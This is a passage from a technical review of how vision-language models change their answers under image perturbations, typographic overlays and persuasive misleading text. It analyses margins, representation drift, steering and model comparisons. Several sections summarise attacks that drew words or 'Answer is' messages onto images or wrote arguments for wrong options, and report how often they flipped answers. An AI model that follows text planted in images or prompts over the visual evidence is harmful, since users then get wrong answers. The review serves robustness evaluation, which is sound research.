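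*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) comes closer to doing so for CLIP-type models. The researchers wrote single words onto ImageNet photographs that an OpenCLIP model had classified correctly. The attack succeeded less often when the model had given the correct label a higher probability on the clean image, whether or not the word was generally effective. It succeeded more often when the model's text vector for the word was more similar to its image vector for the clean photograph.

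One would expect both trends if the margin matters. In a CLIP-type model, a caption's score is its similarity to the image. The clean probability mostly reflects how well the correct label scores against its competitors, and the similarity of the attack word approximates the score of the adversarial option. Subtracting the adversarial option's score from the correct label's score would give the margin between them. Wang, Zhao and Larson plotted the clean probability and the similarity separately, so it remains unclear how much better the margin would predict attack success than either one alone.

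### Confident answers that flip

Some perturbations change answers that had large margins. In the butterfly example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, a two-pixel shift flipped Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, with a large jump in probability. For scale, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 would reduce the margin by 4.4. Rewording the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" also changed the answer to "no".

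Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this single butterfly image to illustrate instability, so it is better evidence that exceptions exist than that they are common. On NaturalBench, however, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with whether its answer stayed the same under all the visual changes, which is strong for a yes-or-no outcome. The correlation with whether the answer stayed the same under rewording was only 0.28. Confidence therefore seems to predict flips from image changes well and flips from rewording poorly, although the researchers do not define how they measured confidence.

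VisualTextTrap also contains exceptions, samples on which the probability of the correct option fell by nearly 1.0. This is possible only if the model started out almost certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.01 lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 9.2. When most of that probability goes to the overlaid option, the model ends up as confident in the wrong answer as it had been in the right one. A threshold on the clean margin high enough to catch these cases would also have flagged almost every other answer.

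Persuasive text in the prompt can have a similar effect on easy questions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages arguing for the wrong option that the models had found most plausible. One message claimed that a flying bird must be sitting because there was no motion blur. A single message lowered average accuracy from 100% to 51.7%.

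Zhang and colleagues call these high-confidence questions, but they selected them by correctness, not margin, so some may have had small margins. The differences between message types are more informative. The table shows accuracy after one message that either repeated the false claim or gave a seemingly logical argument for it.

| Model | Repetition | Logical argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% |
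| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% |

Within each row, only the wording of the message differs. The questions, the clean margins and the wrong option are the same. Yet GPT-4o abandoned nearly three quarters of its correct answers under one wording and a fifth under the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. The clean margin may help rank questions under one kind of message, but it can't predict how many answers a new message will flip or which model will resist it better.

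These accuracies don't measure how far past the boundary the answers moved, so an evaluator who repeats the test should also record the margin after the message. A slightly larger clean margin might have prevented a flip that ends at −0.2, but not one that ends at −5, where the text far outweighed the image.

### How much the shift varies between questions

One way to reconcile these results is that margins predict flips when a perturbation moves all questions by a small and similar amount, and fail when the shifts are large or differ from one question to the next. A simple model helps to test this. Suppose each new margin equals $a m_0 + b$ plus a difference specific to the question, and these differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a "yes" becomes "no" is then

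$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{a m_0 + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The next table uses the earlier example, with $a$ at 0.8 and $b$ at −0.6.

| Clean margin | Predicted new margin | Flips if $\sigma$ = 0.3 | Flips if $\sigma$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.4 | 91% | 58% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | under 0.1% | 31% |

The average shift is the same in both columns, but the margin separates the two questions almost perfectly in one and only modestly in the other. Variation in the shift from question to question therefore makes the margin a poor predictor. A large shift that is the same for every question harms the prediction less, because it moves the boundary further out but the margin still shows which side each question is on. Ranking questions by margin becomes pointless only if the boundary moves beyond nearly all the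 clean margins, because almost every answer then flips.

The best available test is a supplementary experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues. They used questions from a dataset that pairs images with several kinds of text and fitted a line for each kind. The table gives $R^2$ for irrelevant text and for text corrupted to mislead the model about the image.

| Model | Irrelevant text | Misleading text |
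|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.92 | 0.36 |

The line fits misleading text worse in all four models, as expected from the reconciliation. For InternVL3-8B, the share of the variation that the line leaves unexplained rises from 8% to 64%.

The linear fit can remain close even when a false statement contradicts the image and shifts margins by different amounts, as long as the clean margin predicts those shifts. In another experiment, LLaVA received the same kind of false statement with every POPE question, which said that the object was absent when it was present and present when it was absent. $R^2$ was still 0.87. The statement lowered the average margin by 2.63 when the correct answer was "yes" and raised it by 0.59 when it was "no". Because the clean margin usually indicates which answer is correct,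 the line could account for much of the difference between these shifts with a lower slope (0.37).

The other results mostly fit. The weak correlation between confidence and stability under rewording makes sense because a language model wrote new wordings for each question. VisualTextTrap and the persuasive messages also used text written for individual items, and both overturned answers that should have been safe. The butterfly image shows that using the same perturbation on every image doesn't guarantee similar shifts. Moving the image by two pixels may push an important edge into the next patch in one photograph and change almost nothing in another.

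Qwen2-VL-7B is harder to explain, because its $R^2$ on MME was only 0.42 even though it received the same kind of random passages as the other models. Its written answers there flipped on 4.3% of questions when the passage appeared alone and on 42.0% when it was introduced as possibly related. An evaluator could not have predicted from the text that this model would react so differently. Evaluators have to measure whether the shifts are regular for each model and perturbation, and a few hundred questions with clean and perturbed scores are enough for a first estimate of $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$.

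A more decisive experiment would ask the same yes/no questions twice, once with a fixed false sentence and once with a false sentence written for each image. The evaluator would adjust the wording until both versions flipped about the same share of written answers, then plot the flip rate by signed clean margin. If the reconciliation is right, the curve should fall steeply for the fixed sentence and be much flatter for the image-specific ones.

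## What changes inside the model while the answer stays the same

A flip count doesn't include changes that stop short of a flip, so an evaluator can also track the clean answer's margin as the perturbation gets stronger. If the margin falls from 3.0 to 2.1, 1.2 and 0.3 over three increasingly noisy copies of an image, another drop of the same size would flip the answer.

### Margins that shrink before the answer changes

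Wani and colleagues tested for this on 400 SEED-Bench samples with Qwen3-VL-2B. They used Gaussian noise with only low spatial frequencies, only high ones or all of them, scaled by factors from 1/255 to 16/255. In the two images for which they plotted margins, the margin of the clean answer fell steadily as the noise grew, even at noise levels that didn't change the answer.

A second test removed frequencies from the picture. A low-pass filter keeps only the gradual variations below a cutoff, and a high-pass filter keeps only the finer detail above it. Margins again fell smoothly before the answers changed. These curves also cover only two images, so they show that margins can shrink without a flip but not how often this happens. With scores for all 400 samples, an evaluator could report the median margin loss among unflipped answers at each noise level.

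The results for the full sample are harder to interpret. For each image, Wani and colleagues recorded the smallest cutoff at which the answer flipped, and they read the smaller cutoffs under low-pass filtering as a sign of sensitivity to the loss of fine detail. But a smaller cutoff removes more detail, so an answer that flips only at a tiny cutoff stays the same until nearly all the detail is gone. The largest cutoff at which the answer flips would be a better measure of that sensitivity.

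Confidence is not always a useful warning that a model's answers are becoming unreliable. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts one or two of a model's three kinds of input. As corruption increased, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its mean confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Part of the problem is that probabilities compress changes near 100%. For a single answer, the same drop in probability would lower the log-odds from 5.8 to 4.2. The mean also measures confidence in whatever answer the model now gives, so it barely changes when the model switches to a different answer with high confidence. Tracking the margin of the original answer avoids both problems.

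### An unexplained flip rate of 50%

In the noise test, about 50% of answers flipped in all three frequency bands. In the same paper's check on GQA, Gaussian noise flipped only 2.9% of answers.

| | Noise test | GQA check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
| Sample | 400 from SEED-Bench | 100 from GQA |
| Noise level | 1/255 to 16/255 | Not stated |
| Scoring | Log-likelihood of listed options | Not stated |
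| Answers flipped | About 50% | 2.9% |

The dataset and the scoring may explain part of the difference. GQA questions normally have short open answers, and a model may be less likely to switch from "dog" to another answer than to switch between four long descriptions. Weaker noise in the GQA check could explain more of the difference. But if noise of 1/255 was enough to flip half of the SEED-Bench answers, anything weaker would mostly disappear when the software rounded pixel values to whole numbers.

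The 50% also looks odd beside other results for the same model and benchmark. Shrinking an image and resizing it flipped 7.9% of answers, and an optimised attack at 8/255 flipped about 95%. If the 50% is right, barely visible random noise flips far more answers than visible ordinary changes do. The clean and noisy runs may have differed in something besides the noise, such as image resolution or prompt format. Running the noise code with a factor of zero would test this, because the flip rate should be zero if the noise is the only difference.

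Until someone runs that check, the similar rates across bands are weak evidence for Wani and colleagues' conclusion that the model depends on both coarse and fine detail, because a fault in the noise code would affect all bands alike. The margin curves are less vulnerable to such a fault because they compare different noise levels within one procedure.

### Representation drift and its control

Representation drift is the movement of a model's internal activations between the clean and the perturbed input. Wani and colleagues took vectors from the last layer of the language model and measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A distance of 0.1 means little by itself, so they also measured the distance between randomly paired, unrelated images. Dividing the first by the second gives a relative drift:

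$$\text{relative drift} = \frac{\text{mean distance from clean to perturbed}}{\text{mean distance between unrelated images}}$$

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the mean distance between unrelated images was 0.228. Text overlays moved the vector for the model's answer by 0.177, or 77.7% of that distance. Rotation moved it by 8.8% of the same distance, and a sideways shift moved it by 4.1%.

The 77.7% comes from a prompt that lists the options but asks the model to answer in its own words. The vector is an average over the words the model writes, so it changes with the wording even if the meaning stays the same. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions on other measurements. The next table gives cosine distances for all the prompts that list the options and for one that does not.

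| Where they read the vector | Sideways shift | Rotation | Text overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, options not listed | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.134 |
| Before the answer, options listed | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Answer selected from the options | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Answer in the model's own words | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

Overlays cause the most drift in every row, but the amount varies almost fivefold. The two rows measured before the model answers are the most useful, because no generated words affect them.

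These averages also don't show that the vectors moved while the answer stayed the same. They appear to include the 19% of overlaid images whose answers flipped. In addition, Wani and colleagues identified flips by scoring the listed options but measured the 77.7% on freely written answers, which may have changed when the scored choice did not. Separate averages for flipped and unflipped inputs, with both measurements taken from the same prompt, would show whether the vectors move when the answer doesn't.

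Comparing Gemma-3-4B with Qwen3-VL-2B shows that drift tracks flips poorly across models. On the same free-answer measure, overlays moved Gemma's vectors by 0.042, which is 18% of the 0.229 for unrelated images. That percentage is less than a quarter of Qwen's, yet overlays flipped about a fifth of the answers in both models. Rotation moved Gemma's vectors slightly further (0.045) but flipped fewer answers than overlays.

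Wani and colleagues also measured how much neighbouring visual tokens differ, by adding up the squared distances between them. They report that this sum changed more when answers flipped. This was true for sideways shifts, where the average change was 15.3 with a flip and 10.3 over all inputs, but for rotation the change was smaller with a flip (66.8 against 72.7). The standard deviations were between 60 and 102, so the measure is almost useless for predicting which answers will flip.

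### Why a large movement may change nothing

The direction of a movement matters as much as its length. For answers of a single token, the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the entries in the final vector $h$. Ignoring any constant terms, the margin of option $a$ over option $b$ is

$$m = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights for the two options. If a perturbation moves $h$ by $\Delta h$, the margin changes by $(w_a - w_b) \cdot \Delta h$. Any movement at right angles to $w_a - w_b$ runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the margin as it was.

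Suppose the vector has two entries and the margin equals the first. Moving from (2, 0) to (2, 5) leaves the margin at 2, while the much shorter move from (0.2, 0) to (−0.1, 0) flips the answer. An overlay may cause the first kind of movement simply because the model now also correctly represents that the picture contains writing.

At the last layer, drift affects the answer only through the change in margin, which the evaluator can measure directly. Drift in earlier layers may still provide new information, because later layers can turn a movement that seems irrelevant into a change in margin.

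Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether undoing the drift restores the answers. They applied 15 severe corruptions to the images of 765 multiple-choice questions, which lowered the accuracy of three small VLMs by 8 to 12 points. They then shifted and rescaled the vision encoder's activations to match the averages and spreads for clean images. The better version of this correction recovered only 1.0 to 1.6 points.

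The corrected activations had nevertheless become more like clean ones. A simple classifier using the average of an image's visual tokens identified the type of scene with 94.5% accuracy on clean images and 57.6% on corrupted ones. A correction of this kind raised accuracy on corrupted images to 84.0%. Applying it to every token instead recovered almost none of the VLMs' lost accuracy. Moving each token towards its own clean value did restore the VLMs' accuracy, in proportion to the distance moved. The drift in the visual tokens therefore does cause errors, but its average size or direction leaves out most of the information the language model's answers depend on.

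### The push towards "no" on POPE

The direction is easy to follow with yes/no questions because there is only one margin. Wani and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL models blank images with questions from POPE, and the models answered "no" almost every time. This may explain why perturbations pushed the margins of false detections towards "no", as reported earlier. They conclude that the false detections came from fragile visual features and that the model defaults to "no" when a perturbation weakens these features.

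A slight rotation may remove some false detections and lose some true ones. If a model mistakes a cushion for a handbag, the rotation may correct it, but it may also make the model miss a real handbag half hidden under a table. The errors that rotation and rescaling caused were mostly missed objects.

The average margin of −0.96 at the flips is weaker evidence that perturbations push the model towards "no" than it seems. When the clean answer is "yes", every flip must end with a negative margin, whatever the perturbation does to other questions. A fair test would also include questions the model first answered "no" and compare how many answers flip in each direction from margins of similar size. The results there are mixed, because text overlays and crops more often led the model to report absent objects, so the push towards "no" is not a general effect of perturbing the image.

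It also may not occur in other models. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) describes VLMs that are biased towards "yes" and attributes the bias to excess attention to the system prompt in the later layers. If such a model also answers "yes" when given a blank image, losing visual evidence could add false detections instead of removing them.

The choice of tokens can also create an apparent shift in the model's answers. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 3,000 hardest POPE questions. The model answered "Yes" to 45.2% of them. When the researchers instead compared the scores of lowercase "yes" and "no" without a leading space, tokens the model never wrote, 76.0% of the same outputs counted as "yes". Using one pair of tokens for clean images and another for perturbed ones could therefore produce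 a large measured shift even if the model's outputs were unchanged.

### How evidence from image and text adds up

A blurred photograph and a garbled caption both weaken evidence, and the margin depends on how the model combines what is left. Barua and colleagues built a model of this from the 2,765 questions in their study of conflicting images and passages. They measured the margin of the text-supported answer over the image-supported one four times for each question:

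- with the question alone, which gives the prior margin $\pi_0$
- with the passage added, which gives $s_T$
- with the image added, which gives $s_V$
- with both added, which gives the joint margin $s_J$

Subtracting the prior leaves what each source contributes by itself, $e_T = s_T - \pi_0$ for the text and $e_V = s_V - \pi_0$ for the image. The image usually favours the other answer, so $e_V$ is usually negative. The prediction for the joint margin is

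$$\hat{s}_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

where the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are fixed for each VLM and dataset.

For Qwen3.5-4B on everyday photographs, the weights are 0.43 for text and 0.76 for the image. With clean inputs, the averages are 6.13 for the text evidence, −3.01 for the image evidence and −0.15 for the prior. After weighting, the text contributes 2.61 and the image −2.28. Adding the prior gives a predicted margin of 0.18, almost on the boundary. If blur weakened the image evidence to −2.0, the margin would rise to about 0.95 in favour of the text. An answer that already followed the text would not flip, even though the margin had changed by almost 0.8.

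To test the formula, Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on inputs with at most one source degraded, then predicted margins for new questions with both sources degraded. The table gives $R^2$, averaged over three datasets, for this formula and two simpler rules. One rule uses only the source that gives the larger margin, and the other sets both weights to 1. The last column gives the range over the datasets.

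| Model | Stronger source only | Both weights 1 | Fitted weights | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

The formula fits well for three models and moderately for Gemma3-4B. Letting the two sources interact raised $R^2$ by at most 0.001, so simple addition seems to be enough. When the researchers damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out pixels and replacing the passages with vaguer ones, the original weights predicted the margins almost as well as newly fitted ones, with $R^2$ at most 0.021 lower.

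Barua and colleagues call the ratio in the last column the integration bias. On a graph with text evidence on one axis and image evidence on the other, the boundary is the line where the two weighted contributions and the prior sum to zero. The ratio sets the slope of that line, so it differs from a constant offset such as the intercept $b$ in the previous section. The prior shifts the line sideways. For Qwen3.5-4B on photographs, with a prior of zero, text evidence must be about 1.8 times as strong as image evidence to produce a tie.

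A model can therefore follow the text even though it gives more weight to the image. With clean inputs, text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as image evidence, probably because the passages state the answer outright. But some of the smaller biases are uncertain. The ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on real-world scenes falls from 1.44 to 1.09 when the researchers fit averages for each condition instead of individual questions.

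The formula predicts how weakening the image evidence will affect the margin when a caption or passage is also in the prompt, so an evaluator doesn't have to test every combination of blur and text. It does not predict how much a given blur weakens that evidence, so the evaluator still has to measure the image-only margin on the blurred image.

### Steering flipped answers back

The drift measurements don't show which internal changes produce a flip. Jung and colleagues investigated this by editing activations. For each image whose answer had flipped, they subtracted the clean activation vector from the perturbed one at the last token of the prompt. They then looked for the directions that account for most of these differences.

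In one set of 255 flips by Qwen3-VL-8B, eight of 4,096 directions accounted for 49% to 54% of the total squared difference, depending on the layer, compared with 4.7% in random data of the same size. Random data is a weak baseline, though, because changes that leave the answer the same may be just as concentrated. Those changes were about as large as the ones that flipped it (average length 15.6, against 15.2) but pointed in different directions, consistent with the geometry above.

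This concentration in a few directions seems to conflict with Piórczyński and colleagues, who found that shifts in individual visual tokens were nearly at right angles from one image to the next. But when they averaged the shifts over all the tokens of each image, the averages pointed in similar directions across images. The last token of the prompt also gathers information from the whole input, which may be why a few directions capture so much there.

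While the model writes its answer, the method damps the part of the activation vector $h$ that lies in the eight directions:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, U U^\top h$$

Here the columns of $U$ are the eight directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, with $\alpha = 1$ removing that part completely. The edit starts only when the two most likely next tokens are close in probability, and it needs no clean image at that point.

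Across nine combinations of dataset and image change, steering returned 45% to 67% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers to the original answer, and 44% to 56% of Gemma-3-12B's. The original answer could be wrong, so these percentages don't measure gains in accuracy. Steering also changed some answers that had been stable. On clean images, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 80% to 94% of its original answers and Gemma-3-12B kept 70% to 89%.

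Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how often answers flip. For exposure changes on science questions, steering restored 64.5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers but changed 12.1% of the answers that had not flipped. If 10 in 100 answers flip, steering restores about 6 and changes about 11 of the other 90. It restores as many answers as it disturbs when about 16% flip. For Gemma-3-12B, this break-even rate is 38%.

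The results only partly support a causal interpretation. Editing activations along these directions changes the model's answers, but that doesn't show that movement along them caused the original flips. The edits are made where two tokens are nearly tied, and almost any disturbance there might restore the original answer. LEAD, a method that uses no flip directions and only changes how the model continues when it is uncertain, reversed 62.8% of the flips in the same test.

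Jung and colleagues tried directions taken from changes that had not flipped the answer. With these directions, Gemma-3-12B's combined score for restored and preserved answers fell from 73.4 to 61.5 in one test and from 70.0 to 67.9 in another. This suggests the choice of directions matters, but they report no result for eight random directions. How closely an activation lined up with the flip directions was also almost uncorrelated with whether steering worked.

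*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports a more convincing test. It changes the internal codes that mark where each part of the image lies, so there is a definite prediction for each answer. Mirroring these codes from left to right flipped 84% to 96% of answers about left and right, but only 9% to 15% of answers about up and down. Answers also flipped from "left" to "right", which a preference for "left" could not explain.

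A similar test for ordinary flips would copy the clean image's values along the eight directions into the perturbed run, then copy the perturbed image's values into the clean run. If changes along those directions cause the flip, the first edit should restore the original answer, and the second should produce the same wrong answer as the perturbation. The same edits along eight random directions should have neither effect.

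## Comparing models

Larger vision-language models have higher flip rates than smaller ones in some published results and lower rates in others. Flip rates also can't explain why one model changes its answers more often than another. A ranking by flip rate is therefore not enough to choose between models.

### Flip rates by size

Wani and colleagues applied the same perturbations to several sizes of three model families. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the share of text overlays that flipped the answer. It omits Qwen3-VL-32B because its accuracy under log-likelihood scoring was implausible.

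| Model | SEED-Bench accuracy | SEED-Bench overlay flips | MMMU accuracy | MMMU overlay flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 35.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | Not stated | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 43.7% | 38.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 28.5% | 8.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 25.3% | 20.2% |
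| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 25.3% | 31.8% |

Wani and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with size. The table supports this for the two smallest models in each family. But Qwen3-VL-8B flips less often than the 4B model on both benchmarks. On SEED-Bench, its flip rate is 7.4 points lower, even though the two models have almost the same accuracy.

The Gemma rows should be read with caution. The counts of right and wrong answers for Gemma-3-4B on SEED-Bench give an accuracy of 23.2%, not the reported 47.0%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. The MMMU accuracies in the table are also calculated from such counts, with 214 correct answers out of 847 for both Gemma sizes. Gemma's flip rate on MMMU therefore rose without any gain in accuracy, and both models scored so low that their flips may be a poor guide to how they answer in normal use.

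Other studies find different size effects. Westerhoff and colleagues tested models that were all at least 97% accurate on photographs with a blank sticky note. A misleading handwritten word lowered accuracy by 39 points for Gemma 3 4B, 47 for the 12B model and 16 for the 27B model. For LLaVA-1.6, the losses were 39 points at 7B, 41 at 13B and 14 at 34B. In both families, the middle size lost the most accuracy and the largest lost by far the least. Testing only the 4B and 12B Gemma models would have suggested that larger models are less robust. The LLaVA models share one vision encoder, so the improvement at 34B must come from the language model or the training that followed.

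Resistance to misleading input did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew misleading justifications onto images and counted how often models changed their moral judgments. Averaged over three kinds of moral question, the flip rate for InternVL3 fell from 30.0% at 2B to 24.5% at 38B, but the rate for its successor, InternVL3.5, rose from 21.7% at 4B to 30.9% at 38B. Zhang and colleagues put misleading text in the prompt and found that larger models generally resisted it better.

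### Families and reasoning versions

Saxena and colleagues compared nine instruction-tuned models in VLM-RobustBench. The table gives average harmful flip rates as shares of all questions. The last column shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on MMMU-Pro when the researchers removed the images.

| Model | MMBench harmful flips | MMMU-Pro harmful flips | MMMU-Pro loss without images |
|---|---|---|---|
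| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.7% | 2.4% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.5% | 3.6% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 17.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 5.1% | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.3% | 3.9% | 14.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 4.5% | 2.9% | 15.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | 3.6% | 2.8% | 12.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 3.2% | 2.5% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.8 |

On MMBench, the differences between model families are larger than those between sizes. Families also differ in which changes lower their accuracy most. Strong shot noise, the grain typical of low light, lowered MMBench accuracy by about 12 to 13 points for Gemma and InternVL but only 5 to 6 for Qwen and Molmo. For an evaluator choosing a model for a dim warehouse, the noise results are therefore more useful than an average over all 49 changes.

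The clearest rise with size is for Qwen on MMMU-Pro, but the larger Qwen models also gained more from the images and had more correct answers to lose. Dividing the harmful flips by clean accuracy gives 7.5% at 4B, 10.3% at 8B and 10.2% at 30B, so the increase from 8B to 30B disappears. (The 30B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, which makes its size hard to place on the same scale.)

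Qwen also offers "Thinking" versions, trained to reason at length before answering. On clean MMMU-Pro images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% when answering directly and 50.0% in its Thinking version. The average loss over all 133 image settings was about 0.5 points for direct answers and 3.8 for the Thinking version. Under the strongest upsampling, the losses were 8.9 and 23.1 points, leaving almost equal accuracies of 26.3% and 26.9%. The Thinking version lost more because it started higher and its reasoning could not make up for the missing visual evidence.

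On MMBench, where the two versions start within a point of each other, their average accuracy losses were also close, at about 2.5 and 3.0 points. For the 4B model, the losses were about 1.9 and 1.8 points, so reasoning training did not consistently help or hurt. The comparison here uses accuracy because Saxena and colleagues leave the Thinking models out of their comparison of flip rates. They sampled the Thinking models' answers at a temperature of 0.6, so anyone counting flips for these models would also need to know the models' noise floor.

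### Why raw margins do not compare

A model with larger margins than another is not necessarily further from changing its answers, as the example below shows. Model 1 gives the four options of a question the logits 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.0. Model 2 is a copy of Model 1 with every logit doubled.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of A over B, clean image | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Same margin, blurred image | 0.6 | 1.2 |
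| Same margin, text overlay | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Probability of A, clean image | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Model 2's scores are double Model 1's, so its margins are also twice as large. Doubling never changes which option scores highest, so the two models choose the same answer for every possible image and have identical flip rates, even though Model 2's margins make it look much safer. Perturbations shift Model 2's scores twice as far, which cancels the benefit of the larger margins. Log-probability margins between single-token options double in the same way.

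Real models differ in logit scale because of their training. They also differ in calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If both models answer 77% of such questions correctly, Model 1 is well calibrated and Model 2 is overconfident. An evaluator could divide each model's logits by a fitted number, called a temperature, to bring its probabilities into line with its accuracy. In this example, that would remove the difference between the models. In general, it only improves calibration and does not measure how far a perturbation moves the scores.

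### Comparisons that work

Dividing the margin by a typical score shift removes the scale. For one kind of perturbation, let $m_i$ be the clean margin between the top two options on question $i$, and $m'_i$ the margin between the same two options after the perturbation. The normalised margin is

$$r_i = \frac{m_i}{\text{median}_j\,|m'_j - m_j|}$$

where the median runs over a separate set of questions. If blur typically moves the margin by 0.9 in Model 1 and 1.8 in Model 2, the example question has a normalised margin of about 1.7 in both. A third model with a margin of 3.0 and a typical shift of 3.0 would have a value of 1.0, and its answer would be closer to flipping even though its raw margin equals Model 2's.

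The median barely reflects rare large shifts, so two models with the same normalised margins can still have different flip rates. Normalised margins may also be a poor guide to flip rates in models that write out their reasoning. Jung and colleagues found that the probability of a flip in such models hardly depended on the margin in the clean run and stayed between 0.48 and 0.60.

An evaluator can compare the flip rates of models with matched accuracy without using any scores. Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B have matched accuracy on SEED-Bench. On MMBench, the clean accuracies of Qwen3-VL-4B, Molmo2-4B and Molmo2-8B are all within 0.1 points, and their harmful flip rates are 3.7%, 3.6% and 3.2%, respectively. When two models differ in accuracy, the evaluator can limit the count of harmful flips to questions that both first answered correctly. This shared set leaves out the hard questions that only the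 stronger model can answer, and it changes when a third model is added.

Input distance doesn't depend on logit scale either. In the one-gradient estimate given earlier, doubling the logits doubles both the margin and the gradient, so their ratio, the estimated distance, stays the same. Attacks must be equally thorough on both models, and distances should be measured in the original image's pixel values, before each model resizes the image. The attacks should also lower the margin directly, because larger logits make the blocked gradients described earlier more likely.

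### "Sharper yet more fragile" boundaries

Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models have "sharper yet more fragile decision boundaries". A boundary is sharper if the margin changes faster as the input crosses it, and more fragile if a smaller change to the input crosses it. Model 2's margin changes twice as fast as Model 1's, so its boundary is sharper, but it is no more fragile because both boundaries are in the same place. Two models can therefore have identical flip rates but differ in sharpness, so flip rates alone are not evidence of sharpness.

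Their main argument is that harmful and helpful flips generally both increase with model size. Both would increase whenever answers change more often, whatever the reason. They scored every option on every image, so they could test the claim by reporting margins and score shifts for each model size, but they report only flip rates and measures of representation drift.

Alternatively, larger models may be more likely to follow overlaid text because they read it better. The control overlays for Gemma allow a partial check of this explanation.

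| Overlay | SEED-Bench, 4B | SEED-Bench, 12B | MMMU, 4B | MMMU, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 8.4% | 14.8% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Random characters | 12.4% | 19.8% | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| "Answer is" and a letter | 20.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% | 31.8% |

The flip rate for the full message rises by about 11 points on both benchmarks, but for different reasons. On SEED-Bench, 6.4 points of the rise already appear with an empty box, and better reading can't explain those because the box contains no text. On MMMU, the empty box accounts for only 1.2 points and the content of the message for 9.7, as one would expect if the larger model reads the message better or obeys it more readily. Wani and colleagues report no such controls for the larger Qwen models, so the 27.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B could be due to the box itself or to the content of the message.

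Evaluators can separate a model's ability to read a message in an image from its tendency to follow it by also putting the message in the prompt, where every model can read it. When Liu and colleagues did this with misleading justifications, LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its judgment in 41% of cases when the justification was in the prompt but in only 4% when it was on the image. For Gemma-3-27B, the rates were 37% and 28%. The older LLaVA model was just as easy to persuade through the prompt, so it probably failed to read the text in the image.

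*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measures how often attack messages succeed rather than how often answers flip. The gap between prompt and image again depends on the model. GPT-4o followed 35.6% of the messages in the prompt but at most 7.7% of those drawn as images, while Qwen3-VL followed about 48% either way. The success rate rose steeply between font sizes of 6 and about 12 pixels, then levelled off. Asking each model to copy out the text in the image at every font size would show whether a low success rate comes from failing to read the words or from giving them less weight.

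Image resolution is another possible cause. Wani and colleagues note that a shift of 16 pixels covers a different fraction of the input in each model family. If a picture is 448 pixels wide and a model enlarges it to 896, the shift becomes 32 pixels. This could explain differences between families, but not between two model sizes that prepare images the same way. The scoring problems described earlier could produce differences within a family too.

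### Stability without looking

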